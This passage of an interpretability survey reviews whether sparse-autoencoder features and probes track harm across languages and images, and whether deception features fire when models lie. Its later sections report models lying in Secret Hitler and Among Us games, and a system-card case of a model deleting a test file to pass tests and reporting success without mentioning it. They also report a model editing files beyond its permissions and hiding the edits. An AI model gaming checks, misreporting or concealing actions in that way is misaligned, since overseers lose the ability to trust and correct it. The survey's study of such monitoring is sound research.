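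The editing experiments don't test the evaluation account either. They measured the harmfulness, language and fluency of the answers, but not whether the model would say the requested action was wrong.

### Requests that only sound harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested multiple languages with harmless requests that are harder to tell apart from harmful ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole residual-stream vector rather than SAE features, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in English. They then applied it to nine other languages without further training.

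In the easy version of the test, the harmless requests were ordinary instructions from a separate dataset. In the hard version, all the requests came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. An example of this kind of safe prompt, which Zhao and colleagues give, is a question about how to kill the lights in a room. (Balani and Panda's description of the dataset at one point calls the 200 harmful prompts safe. This seems to be a slip, since XSTest includes 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.)

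Their measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include these seven languages:

| Language | Easy harmless requests | Hard harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
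| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe seems to work almost perfectly in every language on easy requests. On hard ones, it remains excellent in English and French but is little better than guessing in Amharic. From easy to hard requests, its score fell by an average of 0.003 in English and 0.276 in the three languages with the least training data. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern.

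Translation errors might explain the decline, especially because Balani and Panda used a fairly small translation model. To check, they translated the requests back into English and measured how closely the result matched the original. Telugu, Vietnamese and Arabic had similar scores, but the decline was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.019 in Vietnamese and 0.039 in Arabic, so bad translation is less likely to be the full explanation. The check could still miss errors with idioms. If the model translated "kill the lights" literally, the Telugu could sound strange or violent, yet translating it back might restore the original English.

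The way a model divides words into tokens may also contribute. Qwen used an average of 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each English word and 5.16 in Amharic. More fragmented text could make a request harder to interpret. Hindi is a counterexample, because it needed 5.34 tokens per English word but had a much smaller decline. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of limited training data.

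The high English score gives only limited support to the concept account, because XSTest mostly tests whether a probe mistakes alarming words for harmful requests. A request to kill the lights and a request to kill a person share a verb, but only the second is about murder, so a probe that recognised that topic could distinguish them. Hard requests of this kind rule out a simple response to alarming words, but many of them change the topic along with the harmfulness.

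*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and have a similar form but ask for different actions. Language models drafted the pairs, and the researchers reviewed every one by hand. They trained a probe on harmful requests and unrelated ordinary instructions, then tested whether it could rank harmful requests above harmless ones on the same topic. Balani and Panda report that, in three model families, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 when the harmful and harmless requests were unrelated to between 0.590 and 0.690 on the matched pairs.

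These figures are compatible with the 0.997 in English because the two probes were trained on different data. Balani and Panda's probe was trained on other XSTest prompts, so it could use whatever distinguishes the safe prompts from the unsafe ones. The probe in *The Entanglement Wall* was trained only on easy contrasts, and it apparently relied mostly on subject matter or other cues that the matched pairs removed. A model could contain better information about harmfulness than such a probe learns to use.

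Harm features selected using unrelated harmless questions could have the same weakness as this probe. *The Entanglement Wall* does not use SAE features or compare languages, so testing shared harm features for this weakness would require matched pairs in each language.

Balani and Panda's probe may also not measure harmfulness. They cite Zhao and colleagues to support their choice of the last prompt token, but their prompts end with the tokens that open the assistant's answer. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal has more influence there. The poor result in Amharic could therefore partly reflect a failure to refuse, even if the model recognises harmful requests at an earlier token.

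### Harmful requests in languages with little data

Low-resource languages, which have little text and few tools for training language models, are a harder case than the eight that Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied 14 languages, including Yoruba. For each language, they subtracted the average residual-stream vector on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. This gives a refusal direction, which points from the harmless average towards the harmful one and doesn't depend on an SAE.

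These directions were approximately parallel across languages, which suggests that the models use similar directions to represent the difference. However, parallel directions don't guarantee that the two groups are well separated. To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For one request, let $a$ be its average distance from the other requests in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is

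$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the researchers averaged this over all requests. If a request is 4 units from its own group and 5 from the other, for example, its score is 0.2. A score near 1 means tight, distant groups, while a score near 0 means that they overlap.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia). She used a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table combines her results with those for three of the languages Wang and colleagues tested.

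| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.356 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 | Not reported |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 0.085 |
| Belarusian | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.169 |
| Tajik | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.046 |

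English had the clearest separation in every model. In Ivanova's experiment, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.345–0.377 for English and 0.045–0.061 for Bashkir, a difference much too large to be sampling error. The model complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 87.9% in Bashkir.

Poor separation and poor refusal don't always occur together, though. Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German in both Llama and the smaller Qwen model, but Llama complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba vectors form compact groups, which raises the score even if the groups are close together. Yoruba's score was much lower in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one, so separation depends on the model as well as the language.

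The information can be present even when the silhouette score is low. Suppose two groups of vectors have 1,000 dimensions, with the same random variation in each. If the groups are ten standard deviations apart along one dimension, a classifier can use that dimension to separate them almost perfectly. But the silhouette score is only about 0.02, because random variation in the other 999 dimensions makes vectors in the same group almost as far apart as vectors in different groups. This is one way the probe in Balani and Panda's easy test could reach 0.977 in Amharic even if the two groups had a low silhouette score.

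Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models often represent a request as harmful but don't refuse it. Across 23 languages and three models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. A direction learned from high-resource languages also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer of them reached the range associated with refusal.

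Suppose a typical harmful request scores 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while a typical harmless one scores 2 in English and –2 in Yoruba. The difference is 6 in both languages, but a threshold of 5 would miss the harmful request in Yoruba. An SAE encoder also has a threshold, so a feature could be inactive for the harmful request in Yoruba even though the two requests are still separable in the residual stream. Aziz and colleagues found that even a few examples in the new language often helped to correct the threshold.

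Their harmless requests were clearly harmless, as were those in the silhouette tests. Balani and Panda's probe did much worse on requests that merely sounded harmful, so they dispute the conclusion that low-resource languages keep a good representation of harmfulness. Both groups could be partly right, since the models may retain a rough distinction between dangerous and everyday subjects while losing finer ones. Testing this with Aziz and colleagues' method would require harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

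Interventions on refusal directions show that models use some of the same information to refuse in many languages, although Ivanova found that directions derived from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect. Like the harm features, these directions may represent the decision to refuse more than the wrongness of a request. Wang and colleagues describe refusal as a later step that depends on recognising harm.

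The choice of layer may also exaggerate the differences between languages. Ivanova measured separation at layer 30, where she had extracted the English direction. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at that layer and most similar to it around layers 35 to 40. The low score of 0.046 therefore comes from a layer that may suit English much better than Bashkir.

Translation adds uncertainty even when someone checks it. The reviewers of the eight-language study checked 100 questions per language and found about 97% of the translations acceptable. To review text in the low-resource languages in her study, Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which are related to them, and she was least confident in the Bashkir translations. Even a correct translation may use wording that no native speaker would, and a request that is harmful in one culture may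 be less harmful in another.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, addressed this with native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then rewrote them to suit local ways of speaking. For each version, the researchers calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the corresponding English difference it retained:

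$$R = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

If the two differences have the same direction and length, $R$ is 100%. It is lower if the difference in the other language is shorter or points in a different direction, and it is negative if the two point in broadly opposite directions. At layer 16, $R$ was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. The Swahili difference had a cosine of 0.46 with the English one, so it was both shorter and in a noticeably different direction.

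The average differences for the corrected translations and the local versions were very similar, with cosines of at least 0.95. Unnatural wording is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak match with English. But averaging over many questions could hide individual local expressions whose harmful meaning the model fails to detect.

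## Vision-language models: whether text and images share features

An image is a harder test than a translation of whether a feature follows a concept, because a translation is still text. Templeton and colleagues reported that several features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, respond to the same concept in both text and images. Other researchers have since trained SAEs on vision-language models, which take both images and text, and measured how common such features are.

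Whether text and images share features depends on the model and on the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In CLIP and similar models, most features are active almost entirely on images or almost entirely on text, although image features and text features often form pairs. In a model that writes text about images, most features are active on both, but fewer than a third of those seem to mean the same thing in both.

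### Words inside pictures

Researchers searched for units that respond to a subject in any form before they used SAEs to do it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. In the image network, they found single neurons that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. One neuron responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character and images of the word "spider".

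These neurons receive only images, so they respond to a word only when it appears in a picture. A cross-modal SAE feature also activates on text that the model receives as tokens.

CLIP can read text in images, which makes it easy to mislead. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that dollar signs placed on a picture of a poodle activated a neuron for finance, and that CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. The labels may exaggerate CLIP's error, since it apparently had no option such as "a meerkat with writing on it". But OpenAI's announcement, also called *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, explains that images of text can often control how strongly CLIP's neurons respond, so the problem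 isn't limited to labels.

Images of wrongdoing often contain writing, so a harm feature that activates on an image may be responding to the words rather than the scene. A scam message is mostly text, a news photograph may have a caption, and a station may have a sign warning about pickpockets. Claude 3 Sonnet's backdoor feature activated on advertisements for keyloggers, but it could have been responding to the words in them.

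To separate the two influences, a researcher can vary the picture and the writing independently. In this invented example, the numbers are the strengths of a feature labelled "covert surveillance":

| Picture | No writing | With the word "spyware" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden camera | 1 | 8 |
| Bowl of fruit | 0 | 7 |

Adding the word raises the feature's strength by 7 on either picture, while replacing the fruit with a hidden camera raises it by only 1. Someone who tested only the camera with the word would see a strength of 8 and might conclude that the feature recognises hidden cameras, even though 7 of those 8 points come from the word.

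### Separate features for images and text

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each embedding is a vector that represents an image or a caption in a space shared by both, and they trained each SAE on both kinds.

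For each feature, the researchers calculated a modality score from its average strength on images and on text:

$$M_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[f_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[f_i]}.$$

A feature active only on images scores 1, and one active only on text scores 0. If a feature has an average strength of 0.9 on images and 0.1 on captions, its score is 0.9. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but they were weak on average. When the researchers weighted the features by average strength, features active mainly on one medium made up almost all of the total.

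These models can still match images with captions, so something must connect the two sets of features. To find the connections, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated a bridge score for each pair of features:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_i(\text{image})\, f_j(\text{caption})\right] \times \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

The score for an image feature and a text feature is an average over matching images and captions. It is high if both features are strong on the same image-caption pairs and have similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards links to a group of text features for related descriptions.

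The researchers also tested how well each feature's direction separates images from text. Many directions barely separated them, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though the features themselves were active almost entirely on one or the other. The SAE's sparsity rule can cause this because it keeps only the strongest features on each input. If images score slightly higher than captions along a direction, its feature may be kept for images but rarely for captions. As with absorption, a feature can therefore be inactive even though the model's vectors contain the information.

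Rare features are also unreliable because they often change when the SAE is retrained. The researchers trained five SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. When they matched the features of any two SAEs as closely as possible, the average similarity was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical directions. The average was 0.92 for the 512 features with the highest average strength, which accounted for about 99% of all activity. Features for common things such as "red" or "two women" appeared in every run, while features for yaks or Valentine's Day hearts often did not.

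A feature for stabbings would probably be rare in a dictionary trained on everyday photographs. Its presence or absence in one dictionary would be weak evidence until researchers had repeated the training several times.

The balance of the training data doesn't explain the division between image and text features. Papadimitriou and colleagues tried seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. Mixtures with more images produced more image features, but the strongest features stayed much the same.

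### Active together, but in different directions

A model might split a concept between two features because it represents the concept along different directions for images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Same Concept, Different Directions* and support it with mathematics and experiments.

A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose that a model represents baseball in images along the direction $(1, 0)$ and in captions along $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Both directions have length one, and their cosine is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. One dictionary has a feature for each direction. Three matching pairs contain different amounts of baseball:

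| Amount of baseball | Image vector | Caption vector | Image feature on the image | Text feature on the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |

The two features have the same strength on every pair, so their correlation is a perfect 1, yet they point in clearly different directions.

A single feature could replace both, but it would be less accurate. The best single direction is halfway between them, about $(0.894,\ 0.447)$. On the last pair, this feature would rebuild both the image and the caption as $(4, 2)$, with a squared error of 5 each. Two separate features rebuild both vectors exactly, and each input still needs only one active feature. Training therefore favors keeping two features for baseball if the SAE is large enough.

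More generally, if the two directions have a cosine of $\rho$ and the concept has strength $z$, Lee and colleagues show that the shared feature has an average squared error of

$$\frac{1 - \rho}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

in each medium. With a cosine of 0.6, the loss is 20% of the vector's squared length, which agrees with the 5 out of 25 in the example. Adding a reward for shared features during training can make the SAE merge the two, but it then has to accept this error.

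To look for such pairs in real models, the researchers trained two SAEs for each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, one on COCO images and one on their captions, with 8,192 features each. They measured how strongly each image feature correlated with each text feature across matching images and captions, and calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the features' directions.

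In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42 (a cosine similarity of 0.58). A similar pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50. Pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer, but even those with correlations of at least 0.8 were mostly still some distance apart. The pattern was the same in larger versions of the four models.

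Some of this distance may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that two SAEs can learn quite different directions even from identical data, particularly for rare features. A useful baseline would be the distance between matching features in two SAEs trained on the same images. If that distance were also around 0.4, the baseball result would be weak evidence of a difference between images and text.

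Correlation is also an imperfect test of shared meaning. If most photographs of surfboards show the sea, an image feature for waves could correlate with a text feature for surfboards. Similarly, an image feature for knives could pair with a text feature for stabbings if the data contained many crime scenes and few kitchens. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less accurate when images and captions match poorly.

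The researchers have better evidence that the pairs are useful overall. They trained new SAEs on CLIP embeddings of about 2.8 million captioned images, then tried to find the right caption for a COCO image from its SAE features alone. With one SAE for both images and text, the top-ranked caption was correct 6.1% of the time. With two separate SAEs, it was almost never correct, because the same feature number refers to unrelated features in each SAE. Renumbering the text features to match the image features they correlated with raised accuracy to 16.0%.

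Steering gave a similar result. For each of 80 kinds of object, the researchers found the text feature that best distinguished captions mentioning it. They then added the direction of the matching image feature to images without that object. A search for similar images then retrieved the object more successfully than with the comparison methods. The matched text and image features can therefore correspond to the same object even though they are separate dictionary entries.

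### One dictionary inside a model that writes text

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. This model can answer questions about images, whereas CLIP can only compare images with captions. They trained SAEs on Qwen's residual stream after layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, using a single dictionary at each layer for both image patches and text tokens.

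The researchers used photographs with captions written by another model, and collected the image patches and words that activated each feature. A vision-language model described the patches. A language model then summarized each feature's images and text separately, and judged whether the two summaries were consistent. The table gives the results for the ordinary SAEs, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

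| Layer | Features with both summaries | Of these, consistent summaries | Consistent features as a share of all summarised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 29.4% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 32.2% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 30.8% | 20.2% |

Most features were active on both images and text, but only a fifth to a quarter had summaries that agreed across the two. In a modified SAE that the researchers also trained, one feature had the summary "pug dog" for images but responded to the word "umpire" in text. Another responded to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text. Other features in the same SAE did match, including one for dogs with their tongues out.

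A researcher who checked only whether a feature was active on both images and text would count the pug feature as cross-modal. That test is also too weak for harm features. A feature labelled "betrayal" may be active on some photographs, but this is evidence of a shared concept only if the photographs show something related to betrayal.

Some matches might be missed because of how the automatic summaries are worded. For one feature, the image summary was "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" and the text summary was "Big Ben". These probably refer to the same building, but a model that compared only the wording could miss the match. But the criterion was also lenient, since any consistency score above zero counted as a match, so some matches may be false. Having people check a sample would show which error is more common.

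The modified SAE groups neighbouring patches into regions and discourages features from spreading across several of them. It raised the proportion of consistent summaries at every layer, to between 31.9% and 36.6%, but reduced the share of features with both summaries. At layer 15, that share fell from 68.1% to 40.4%, so consistent features fell from 21.9% to about 14% of all summarised features. Only layer 5 improved on both measures.

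### Why the bridge result can still be right

Papadimitriou and colleagues found few features that were equally active on images and text, but this doesn't contradict the 2024 result for Claude 3 Sonnet. They studied embeddings in a space built for comparing images and captions. In CLIP, separate networks produce the image and caption vectors, and an image's vector only has to be more similar to the right caption's vector than to those of other captions. Images can therefore remain in one region of the space and captions in another.

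In a model that writes about images, the layers that process both image and text vectors can treat a photograph of a bridge and a sentence about it similarly if their vectors share some directions. This may be why Liao and colleagues found so many features active for both images and text. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AIMv2 also learned by predicting sequences, yet its embeddings showed the same division as CLIP's. Anthropic recorded vectors in the middle of its model, and where the vectors are recorded could matter as much as the type of model.

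The dictionary's training data also affects which features appear to be shared. Anthropic's SAEs were trained only on text, so none of their features could specialise in images. In the baseball example, the text feature has a strength of 3 on the image vector $(5, 0)$, since $5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 3$. In a dictionary with only text features, it could easily be the strongest feature on a photograph of a baseball game, and it would then look like a shared feature.

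An SAE trained on both text and images could include an image feature that activates at strength 5 on the same vector. If the sparsity rule allowed only one active feature, the SAE would keep the image feature and set the text feature to zero. The result would change from "shared" to "separate" even though the model stayed the same.

The text feature would also describe the image poorly. At a strength of 3, it rebuilds $(5, 0)$ as $(1.8,\ 2.4)$, leaving a squared error of 16 out of 25. A text-only dictionary can therefore show that an image shares something with text about the same subject, while missing most of what the model represents about the image. Training both kinds of SAE on the same layer and testing them on the same photographs would show how much the choice affects the bridge result.

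The studies also define a shared feature differently. A feature nine times stronger on images than on text has a modality score of 0.9, so Papadimitriou and colleagues would treat it as mostly an image feature. Liao and colleagues could count it as active in both media if it produced a summary for each. Templeton and colleagues only ranked features on particular photographs.

### Images of violence and betrayal

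None of these three SAE studies was designed to test features for violence, abuse or unsafe content, and none compared harmful images with harmless look-alikes. Their published examples are mostly ordinary subjects such as baseball, dogs and surfboards.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists a "toxic" neuron in CLIP that responds to both hate speech and sexual content. Sexual content need not involve any wrongdoing, so the neuron seems to respond to material that people often consider unsuitable. Goh and colleagues suggest that the neuron might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. If so, the neuron would help the model recognise the subject without encoding a judgment about it.

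Another neuron responds to Hitler's face and Nazi symbols, but also to loosely related things such as German food. A third combines terrorism with Islam, which the researchers give as an example of bias. A safety system that used this neuron to detect terrorism could mistake innocent religious images for a threat. Goh and colleagues preferred not to call such units "concept neurons" because the name might encourage people to read too much into them. They compared these neurons to topic features instead, which supports the topic account.

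Harmless look-alikes would help to test whether SAE features do better, but they don't all test the same thing:

| Image | What it has in common with a photograph of a stabbing | What activity on it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | A blade, blood and a wound | The feature responds to injury or blood and not to an attack |
| Film still | An apparent attack, with actors | The feature responds to depicted violence, whether or not anyone was hurt |
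| News photograph of a stabbing | A real attack | The feature responds to violence, even when there is a good reason to show it |

Surgery is the clearest control for the topic account, because the subject matter is similar but nobody is doing wrong. A film still is harder to interpret, since it may look exactly like a real attack. The news photograph, unlike the other two, shows real wrongdoing, so a feature for violence should be active on it, while a feature for content that a model should refuse to discuss perhaps should not. All three may also contain writing, such as subtitles, captions or hospital signs, which researchers would have to remove or vary.

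Betrayal is harder to test because an image may not show it. A photograph of a man handing over an envelope looks the same whether he is selling a friend's secret or delivering an invitation. Liao and colleagues found that in layer 20 of Qwen, "betrayal" was a prominent theme in the text summaries of features, whereas common themes in the image summaries included "foot" and "head". These are only the most common themes, so an image feature for betrayal could still exist among the rest.

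A researcher could supply the missing information in a sentence before the photograph, using a model that processes the text first. The picture would be the same in both cases, but a betrayal feature should be active only after the sentence about the secret. This result would show that the model had combined the text with the image, but not that it could recognise betrayal from the image alone.

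## Deception features and the model's own lies

A feature can activate on stories about deception in every language but not when the model itself deceives someone. The sentence "I am a Liberal" is the same whether or not the speaker is lying, so a feature that tracks deception as a topic may not activate on it. A feature that tracks the act of deceiving would have to depend on what the model has been told about itself.

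The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet examined only one false statement that the model made without steering, its claim to have forgotten a word. Two studies from 2025 collected many more by having models play games in which lying helps them win. In one, features with "deception" in their labels were mostly inactive during lies, but in the other, a few features identified the deceptive players well.

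### Labelled features in Secret Agenda

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority of Fascists wins if the other players elect its leader. Each model received an invented transcript in which it was the Fascist Leader. By the sixth round, the other players had nominated it for president and were demanding to know which side it was on. The rules banned lying but made clear that nobody would enforce the ban.

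Each of the 38 models lied at least once in its 2 to 30 trials. The models were prompted to play "ruthlessly to win", so the game tests whether a model can lie but provides little evidence of how readily it would do so unprompted.

The researchers used a published dictionary of about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 and searched its automatically written labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active during lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples.

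Even the secrecy feature may have been responding to the game, since every player's role is secret. The natural control is to assign the model the Liberal role and have it truthfully say "I am a Liberal." DeLeeuw and colleagues leave additional control conditions to future work. Some of their other examples came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 concealed insider trading from its managers. Gemma only read those lies, so the inactive features there show that the labels can also fail to predict activation on another model's deception.

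For steering, the researchers switched to Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. They replaced the political parties with snails and slugs, and tried more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment. Turning any single deception feature all the way down did not stop the model from lying about its side, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

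Suppressing the features may have failed because they were already inactive during the lie, as they mostly were in Gemma. In that case, the model would not need those features to lie, but the experiment wouldn't show what it used instead.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Strengthening "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Strengthening "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions in the style of a public apology, an effect the label doesn't suggest.

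### Features chosen by contrast in Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while two impostors secretly kill them and pretend to work. At meetings, the players discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone. The prompts included the rules but no advice on how to deceive.

The researchers define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead for advantage. An impostor who changes the subject with a true remark is deceiving without lying. GPT-4o-mini rated the players' actions for both.

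Golechha and Garriga-Alonso first trained probes on the residual stream of Microsoft's Phi-4, using contrasting examples from outside the game. On the game, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, where 0.5 is guessing. But they did not work on a set of true and false answers to factual questions. The researchers suspect this is because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone when it merely processes a false answer. For example, when given the start of a false claim that crossed eyes get stuck, Phi-4 went on to say that they get tired and sore. If this explanation is right, the probes respond to something closer to intent than to falsehood. They might also depend on an instruction or a role that calls for dishonesty, which the factual questions lacked.

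The researchers took SAE features from Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model factual questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, and selected the features that differed most between the two instructions. They then tested how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates in the game.

| Feature's label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
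| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive | 0.526 |
| Four features for honesty, humility or factual information | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The features labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" behave in opposite ways despite their similar labels. The second scored 0.182, which means it was usually stronger for crewmates, so a monitoring system that relied on its label would mostly flag honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to people analysing deception rather than practising it, which would make sense because crewmates spend their meetings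 working out who is lying.

Steering failed here as well. Small edits did not change how the impostors played, and larger ones made them incoherent. In the published example, which used the highest-scoring feature, the impostor wrote "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and repeatedly promised to be transparent. The edit made the model talk about honesty, as expected under the topic account, but did not produce a usable honest player.

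### Separating the role from the lie

The scores in the table compare impostors with crewmates, not lies with true statements. The model's instructions name its role, so a feature could score well by responding to the role alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that impostors make 100 statements, of which 70 are lies, and crewmates make 100 true ones. A feature that is active on everything impostors say and on nothing crewmates say would then have an AUROC for lies of

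$$\frac{100 + 0.5 \times 30}{130} \approx 0.88,$$

where the 30 true statements by impostors count as ties. That is an impressive score for a feature that doesn't respond to lying at all.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons such as this. They also found that their probes responded to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". In the latest version of their paper, *Among Us*, they propose games that separate deception from fixed roles as future work.

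*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset that separates the two within Among Us. It contains 6,464 statements by seven AI players, with true and false statements from both roles. Such data can distinguish the two kinds of feature:

| Statement | Feature for the impostor role | Feature for lying |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor lies | Active | Active |
| Impostor tells the truth | Active | Inactive |
| Crewmate lies | Inactive | Active |
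| Crewmate tells the truth | Inactive | Inactive |

Crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 of their lies came from replaying the situation with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. A feature could miss these lies and still respond to lies a model tells unprompted. The dataset also excludes the many statements that mislead without being false. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that language models playing Among Us mostly equivocate and seldom lie outright.

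### Why the two studies seem to disagree

DeLeeuw and colleagues picked features by their labels, while Golechha and Garriga-Alonso picked them by their activity. Choosing by activity is probably the better method, but this difference can't fully explain the different results. A keyword search for "deception" would have found both the feature that scored 0.851 and the one that scored 0.182, and the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions selected both. Only the test on the game showed that the two features behave differently.

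The studies also measured success differently. DeLeeuw and colleagues looked at whether a feature was active during lies, while AUROC measures whether it is stronger for one role than for the other. A feature that was active on 28% of impostors' actions and never on crewmates' would have an AUROC of 0.64 ($0.28 + 0.72 \times 0.5$). It would look moderately useful as a detector by AUROC but mostly dormant by DeLeeuw and colleagues' measure. The detection results also come from different models and dictionaries, so nobody has yet compared the two ways of choosing features on the same lies.

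Both teams steered Llama 3.3 70B using Goodfire's features, and neither found an edit that reliably made it honest while it continued to play properly.

### Features active during a model's own misconduct

In games, the rules give models a reason to deceive. System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's testing, sometimes describe misconduct that nobody asked for. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a programming task in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

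A feature related to "self-aware rule breaking" was active as the model deleted the file, as were others indicating that the action might be illegal or harmful. This evidence bears more directly on the model's own wrongdoing than anything in the 2024 study. But the model had just written out its argument for why deletion didn't count as modification, and a feature for text about loopholes could have responded to that reasoning, just as it would to a story about a dishonest accountant. Anthropic's account doesn't compare this deletion with a similar one that the user had allowed.

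Other incidents involved more active concealment. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that an early version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then hid the edits from the project's change history. The system card, which the newsletter quotes, says that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Such cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey said that internal signals of this kind didn't always appear in the model's responses, according to TechRadar. In those cases, the features may have provided information that a reader of the responses would have missed.

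If researchers find a transcript because a manipulation feature is active, that activity can't also confirm the label. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, describes a system that sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which features for deception, reward hacking and similar concepts reached the 99th percentile of activity. A percentile threshold will flag some transcripts even if the model never deceives anyone. It would be more useful to compare how often flagged and unflagged transcripts contain manipulation.

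### A wrong label or a missing representation

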